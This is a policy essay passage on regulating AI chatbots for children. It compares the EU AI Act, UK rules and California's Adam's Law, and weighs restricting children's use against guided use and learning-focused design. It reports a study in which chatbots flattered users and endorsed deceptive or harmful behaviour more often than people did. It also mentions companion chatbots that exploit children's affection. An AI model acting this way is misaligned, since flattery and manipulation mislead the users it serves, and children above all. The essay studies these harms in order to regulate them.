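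### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age "with the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a regulator would not have to prove that a company meant to manipulate children, but would still have to show that the system exploited a child's age-related vulnerability, materially changed the child's behaviour, and caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

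The ban would clearly cover a toy that used a four-year-old's affection to talk them into something dangerous. It is less clear whether it covers an AI companion that a teenager finds hard to leave, because a regulator would have to separate the effect of the design from ordinary enjoyment. The ban is a poor fit for pupils who outsource their homework to a chatbot, because the chatbot does what they ask and any harm to their learning builds up over months.

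The Act also has stricter rules for some AI in education, including systems that evaluate what pupils have learned. These rules are meant to make these systems accurate, fair and open to human oversight. They do not require a general-audience chatbot to leave any of the work to the pupil.

*CAISE Notes* (Sarah, Project CAISE, 2026) reports that the British Secretary of State told Parliament in September 2026 that the government wanted to go slower on restricting young people's use of chatbots because so much was happening in AI. Sarah finds it reasonable for a government to admit that it might regulate a fast-changing technology badly, but adds that regulating such technology is part of its job.

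Britain already has some relevant rules. The Online Safety Act deals with illegal and harmful content, mainly on social media and search engines, and the Age Appropriate Design Code covers how online services use children's data. Neither was designed to protect learning. The Department for Education has come closer with its product safety standards for generative AI in English schools, which it extended in 2026 to cover pupils' cognitive and emotional development. But these standards are only guidance, and they don't cover the chatbots pupils use at home.

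### What a duty about learning would change

Adam's Law requires companies to assess four kinds of harm: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. A chatbot could write all of a pupil's essays for five years without causing any of these harms as the law defines them.

Some of its rules may work against learning. A pupil can copy answers in a few minutes, but one who works through hints could reach the one-hour limit in the middle of a problem. In the Chinese county, pupils who used AI for five hours or more a week had the largest losses, but the Californian limit allows 14 hours. The limits make more sense for companionship, where long sessions are themselves more of the problem.

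Another conflict is that Adam's Law turns off the use of earlier conversations by default, while a tutor has to know what a child managed yesterday to give less help today. The law makes an exception for information needed to apply a user's preferences, including educational settings, but it is unclear whether a record of progress would qualify. A company might avoid the problem by storing only that the child solved 365 ÷ 6 after one hint, without keeping the conversation. This would also better protect the child's privacy.

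Legislators could add loss of learning to the harms that companies must assess before release. A company would then have to explain how its chatbot responds to requests that are likely homework, and test what pupils can do on their own afterwards. Letting families sue over poor marks would be difficult, because marks can fall for many reasons. Requiring companies to run tests and publish the results would be more workable, and it would produce evidence that hardly anyone outside the companies can now collect.

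### Restriction or guided use

The best argument for restriction is that it does not depend on a child's judgement or an attentive parent. A 13-year-old in distress would struggle to notice that a chatbot is flattering them, and one mistake can be irreversible. Parents cannot reasonably supervise every conversation, and Newsom said at the signing that they "can't compete with the engineering". The California Senate's *A Victory for Children* quotes Adam Raine's parents, who say companies released powerful companions to children with "vastly inadequate protections". On this view, companies should show that a product is safe before children use it, as they would have to with a medicine.

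Supporters of guided use reply that children will meet AI anyway and need practice while adults are still around to help. A teenager kept away from chatbots until 18 would start using them with no experience of checking an answer or ending a conversation. Restriction can also deny help to a disabled pupil, or information to a teenager who is afraid to ask an adult for it. Newsom made part of this case a year earlier, in the message reproduced in California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025). He objected that the stricter bill might in effect ban minors from using these products, and argued that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely. Zhao similarly warns that relying too much on protection can reduce children's autonomy and participation.

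UNICEF's research office, Innocenti (2026), describes the evidence as sparse and lagging far behind the spread of AI. This is a reason to be cautious about both companion chatbots and claims that lessons in using AI protect children. PISA found no general link between lessons in judging AI output and science scores, and no trial has yet shown that practising with a companion chatbot makes a child less likely to depend on one.

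The dispute is easier to resolve when it is about particular features instead of access to AI as a whole. Children lose very little if a law bans chatbots from pretending to be in love with them, because they do not need practice with such chatbots. Banning access altogether, however, would take away the practice they need in deciding whether to accept an answer. Most of Adam's Law restricts particular features, although it also lets parents block access for children under 16.

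The law's weakest point for guided use is that it treats a 17-year-old much like a seven-year-old. Only a parent can change the time limits, and if no parent has linked an account, nobody can change them. The law could instead have let older teenagers set their own limit within a maximum and loosen it gradually. This would be a form of fading, but parents would have to accept that some teenagers would choose badly.

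### Can good design survive business incentives?

Both guidance and guided use assume that someone will build the better product. Prieto and Dimitriadis (2026) doubt that good intentions are enough in *An emancipatory vision for designing (generative) AI for learner flourishing*. Dependence also comes from forces outside the design process, including economic incentives and people's tendency to take the easiest path. Finding out what people need and value may therefore not prevent harm, though designers often assume it will. For example, a company may learn from a workshop that children want hints and still earn more from a product that gives them answers.

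Prieto and Dimitriadis propose ten principles, including help that fades as soon as possible, activities that send learners away from the screen, and AI that does not pose as a person. They would start with the smallest tool that supports the intended learning, then measure its effects over different periods in the classroom and at home. The tool would succeed if learners outgrew it. This goal is close to Pea's demand for fading, but it would make a subscription harder to sell. Prieto and Dimitriadis present the principles as tentative and have not tested them in a product.

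For example, companies can have an incentive to let AI flatter users. The Californian committee's analysis cites a Stanford study in which AI endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Users trusted the flattering AI more and wanted to use it again, so "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement". If only one company removed the flattery, it might lose users to others that kept it.

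A law that binds every company can reduce that disadvantage, which is the best reply to the argument from incentives. Companies do not oppose every restriction, since Lecher reports that OpenAI supported Adam's Law. Trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June draft unless legislators amended it, and another group complained that the costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups. But the law changes incentives only for the behaviour it covers, which does not include doing a pupil's homework.

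Another reply is to remove the profit motive. Khan Academy is a non-profit, and Estonia's government helps to pay for its school app, yet pupils often ignored Khan Academy's product and preferred ordinary chatbots to Estonia's. So profit cannot be the whole explanation. These cases fit the other half of Prieto and Dimitriadis's argument, that people choose what is easiest at the time, which is a problem for non-profits too.

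A tool's effect on agency depends on which part of the work it takes over. Speech-to-text software, for example, gives a pupil who cannot write by hand more agency by taking over the typing. Prieto and Dimitriadis are therefore less convincing when they describe agency as close to a zero-sum game, in which people lose whatever agency they give to their tools.

Schools could change suppliers' incentives without waiting for a law, because they buy software for many children at once. A district could make part of the price depend on how well pupils do on an unassisted test some weeks later, compared with similar classes that don't use the product. The supplier would then earn more if pupils learned to manage without its help. The supplier would also have a reason to teach to the test, so the district should choose the questions and keep them secret.
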